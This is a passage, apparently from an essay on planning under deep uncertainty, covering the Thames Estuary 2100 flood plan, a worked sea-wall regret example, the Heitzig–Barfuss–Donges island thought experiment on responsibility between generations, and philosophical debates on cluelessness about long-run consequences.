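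The Thames Estuary 2100 plan fixes the heights that the defences must reach but not the dates, so the deadlines move earlier if the sea rises faster. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials check the condition of defences, the number of homes and the latest climate projections every five years, and update the plan every ten. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the first full update, in 2023, changed two of the three main deadlines.

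| Step | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise walls upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the end-of-century option | 2050 | 2040 |

The 2012 plan favoured two options, upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 the costs and benefits of all the options had moved closer together, so a government that had committed to one of those two in 2012 might have spent money on it and ruled out a better choice.

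Delay works only if planners can still act in time. Suppose a barrier becomes inadequate once the sea is 50 centimetres higher, and a replacement takes 30 years. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, the planners must start when it has risen 35 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year, they must start at 20 centimetres. The trigger therefore depends on a forecast of the rate, and a sudden loss of ice could leave planners too little time.

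The Thames plan allows 30 years between choosing an option in 2040 and having it in operation by 2070. In August 2026, senior Environment Agency officials told the Financial Times that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, attributes this to faster wear, because extreme weather has made operators use the gates more than expected. If a replacement still takes 30 years, the decision is due by 2030 at the latest and may already be overdue. This is evidence that monitoring can reveal a wrong assumption, but that it can do so when little time is left to respond.

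Funding is another difficulty. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* gives a cost of about £16.2 billion for the whole plan from 2023 to 2100, around 50 percent more than the 2012 estimate. The IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* gives a cost of at least £20 billion for replacing the barrier alone. Later governments will have to find most of the money.

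### Successors who may not follow the plan

The table's figure of 80 for the raisable wall in the severe future assumes that a later council raises it. That council could instead sell the land for housing, or put off the work because the last thirty years have been dry. The town would then lose 210, the low wall's 200 plus the 10 it spent keeping the land.

If the planners list "severe, and nobody raises the wall" as a fourth future, the largest regret is 140 for the raisable wall, 130 for the low wall and 50 for the high wall, so the high wall now minimises the largest regret. Choosing by average loss is less sensitive to this addition. If there is an even chance that successors fail to act, the raisable wall's average loss in the severe future is 145. With only the mild and severe futures possible, the raisable wall then has the lowest average loss if p is between about 15 and 35 percent,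 a much narrower range than 7.7 to 80 percent.

The present council can make neglect harder by placing a legal covenant on the land or by creating a fund that can pay only for raising the wall. Either measure would also bind successors who may have good reasons to change course, such as the invention of a cheaper defence.

### Whether to leave the island

Heitzig, Barfuss and Donges (2018), in *A Thought Experiment on Sustainable Management of the Earth System*, study a starker choice between generations. A small tribe lives on an island and eats the fruit of one great tree. Someday a storm will destroy the tree, and the tribe will have to live on grass forever. The tribe could instead cut down the tree, build a boat and sail to a rich, empty land. The voyage would last a generation. The people who set out would suffer at sea and never see the land, but all later generations would live well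 and safely.

The island stands for a world that grows richer while it manages a dangerous climate. The voyage stands for a rapid end to fossil fuels that leaves one or a few generations worse off. Heitzig and colleagues simplify the dilemma by setting each generation's welfare to either 1 or 0 and assuming that everyone knows the odds, and they do not claim that humanity faces exactly this choice.

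Suppose each generation counts for w times as much as the one before, and the tree has a chance c of falling in each generation. If the tribe leaves now, every generation from the present one on has a good life except the one at sea, which gives a total of

1/(1 − w) − w

If it always stays, the expected total is

1/(1 − w(1 − c))

With generations of 30 years, Stern's pure time preference of 0.1 percent a year makes w about 0.97, and leaving is better if c is above about 0.09 percent. Nordhaus's 3 percent makes w about 0.41, and leaving is better only if c is above about 46 percent. The two values therefore lead to opposite advice for almost any realistic risk.

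If plans are judged by expected totals, waiting a few generations before leaving is never the best plan, because if it will be right to leave later, it is already right to leave. Delay can look attractive under other criteria. Heitzig and colleagues consider a tribe that cares about how likely it is to regret its choice, rather than how large the regret would be. If c, the chance that the tree falls in a given generation, is below 50 percent, leaving one generation later will probably turn out better than leaving now, because the tree will probably stand that long. Every generation can reason the same way, so nobody ever leaves. Yet at 5 percent per generation, the tree has a 51 percent chance of falling within 14 generations.

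So far, a single planner has decided for all generations. Heitzig and colleagues instead treat each generation as a separate decision-maker that cares about the others but cannot control their choices. They use a measure of welfare that penalises inequality, risk and unfairness. With c at 5 percent and w at 0.805, a generation prefers to stay if it expects the next one to leave, but prefers to leave if it expects the next one to stay and the one after that to leave.

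Several patterns of behaviour are then stable. The even-numbered generations may leave and the odd-numbered ones stay, or the reverse. In another pattern, each generation stays with a probability of about 84 percent. Every generation rates this pattern as worse than either of the others, and there is about a 20 percent chance under it that the tree falls before anyone leaves. The present generation cannot work out which pattern its successors will follow, even if it is sure that they will be rational.

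Heitzig and colleagues propose a theory of responsibility in which this uncertainty is not an excuse. A generation's responsibility depends on how much it could reduce the chance of a bad outcome, assuming the worst behaviour it can fear from others. If every later generation stays, the tree eventually falls. The present generation could prevent this by leaving, so if it stays, it is fully responsible for the collapse, as is each later generation that stays. Heitzig and colleagues deliberately let these shares add up to more than 100 percent, because otherwise each bystander at a street fight could claim almost no responsibility for stepping in. But a generation that leaves is responsible for the suffering at sea, which would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening if that generation had stayed.

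The theory seems right to say that hoping for braver successors is no excuse for staying. Its case for leaving is less convincing, since the generation at sea has no say and gains nothing. In the example, the tribe also knows that the new land is safe and that the boat will arrive. In a real transition, planners would have only a range of probabilities for each.

### Cluelessness about the distant future

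The philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that nobody can be guided by the long-run effects of what they do. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose descendants include Adolf Hitler.

Lenman argues that if consequentialism were true, people would have almost no idea which acts are right. According to consequentialism, an act is right or wrong because of all its consequences, however distant. He claims that many ordinary acts change who is later born, and that these changes spread through descendants instead of dying away. A sea wall, for example, changes who lives in the town, who meets whom and which children are born. He infers that people can foresee only a tiny part of an act's consequences and know nothing about the rest.

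The usual reply is that unknown effects cancel out on average, because saving someone's life is as likely to prevent a tyrant as to produce one. Suppose a wall does 1 unit of foreseeable good, and the total value of its other effects follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1,000. Building the wall then has only a 50.04 percent chance of turning out better than not building it, but the average gain is still 1 unit, the same as if there were no other effects.

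Lenman thinks such a reason is too weak to matter. He imagines choosing between two plans for the D-Day landings when the only known difference is that one would lead to a dog breaking its leg. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006) that the example is persuasive because a dog's leg is trivial. If one plan would save a large number of lives at the start, that would be a good reason to choose it, however uncertain the rest of the war was. Cowen's reply seems right, provided the unknown effects really are balanced.

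In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepted that reply for what she called simple cluelessness, where there is no reason to expect the unknown effects to favour either act. She thought a harder problem arises when there are reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them, because we then can't assume that they cancel. Charities that prevent deaths from malaria also change the size of later populations, which could help or harm people for generations. A sea wall protects a town, but it may also encourage people to build on the low ground behind it, so that a later failure kills more of them.

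In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Mogensen combined concern for everyone, whenever they live, with the claim that the evidence about indirect effects supports only a wide set of probabilities. He added the maximality rule, which permits any option unless another is better under every probability in the set. Together, these imply that someone is permitted to give to a charity that grants wishes to sick children even though another charity would prevent many deaths from malaria.

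Suppose the town's wall has a foreseeable benefit of 30, and its long-run effects average anywhere from −500 to +500, depending on which probability in the set the council uses. The total then ranges from −470 to +530, so the council may either build or not build. Both options remain permissible if the foreseeable benefit doubles to 60, and the council would have to build only if that benefit exceeded 500.

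To reject the conclusion, planners have to give up one of its premises. They could follow Broome and use a single best estimate, but an estimate of effects five centuries ahead would be little more than a guess. They could reject the maximality rule and count how many committee members favour each option. If each member counts equally, 53 percent favour the wall, but the council would then have to defend its way of counting, as advocates of robust satisficing do. Or they could deny that a council must weigh everyone equally. Elected councillors plausibly have special duties to the town's residents and their near descendants, who would receive most of the wall's foreseeable benefits. This is probably the best reply for a council, but it does not help a foundation or a treaty conference that aims to benefit the whole of the future.

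Planners might instead concentrate on preventing permanent outcomes, such as the tribe's collapse, because people can foresee their effects far into the future. This helps if collapse would be worse than almost anything that could follow from preventing it. Someone who thinks later people might do great harm, or suffer it, would need an argument that the future is likely to be good on balance. Keeping options open has the same limitation. A later council with land to spare can raise its wall, but whether that is better in the very long run depends on what the people behind the wall go on to do.
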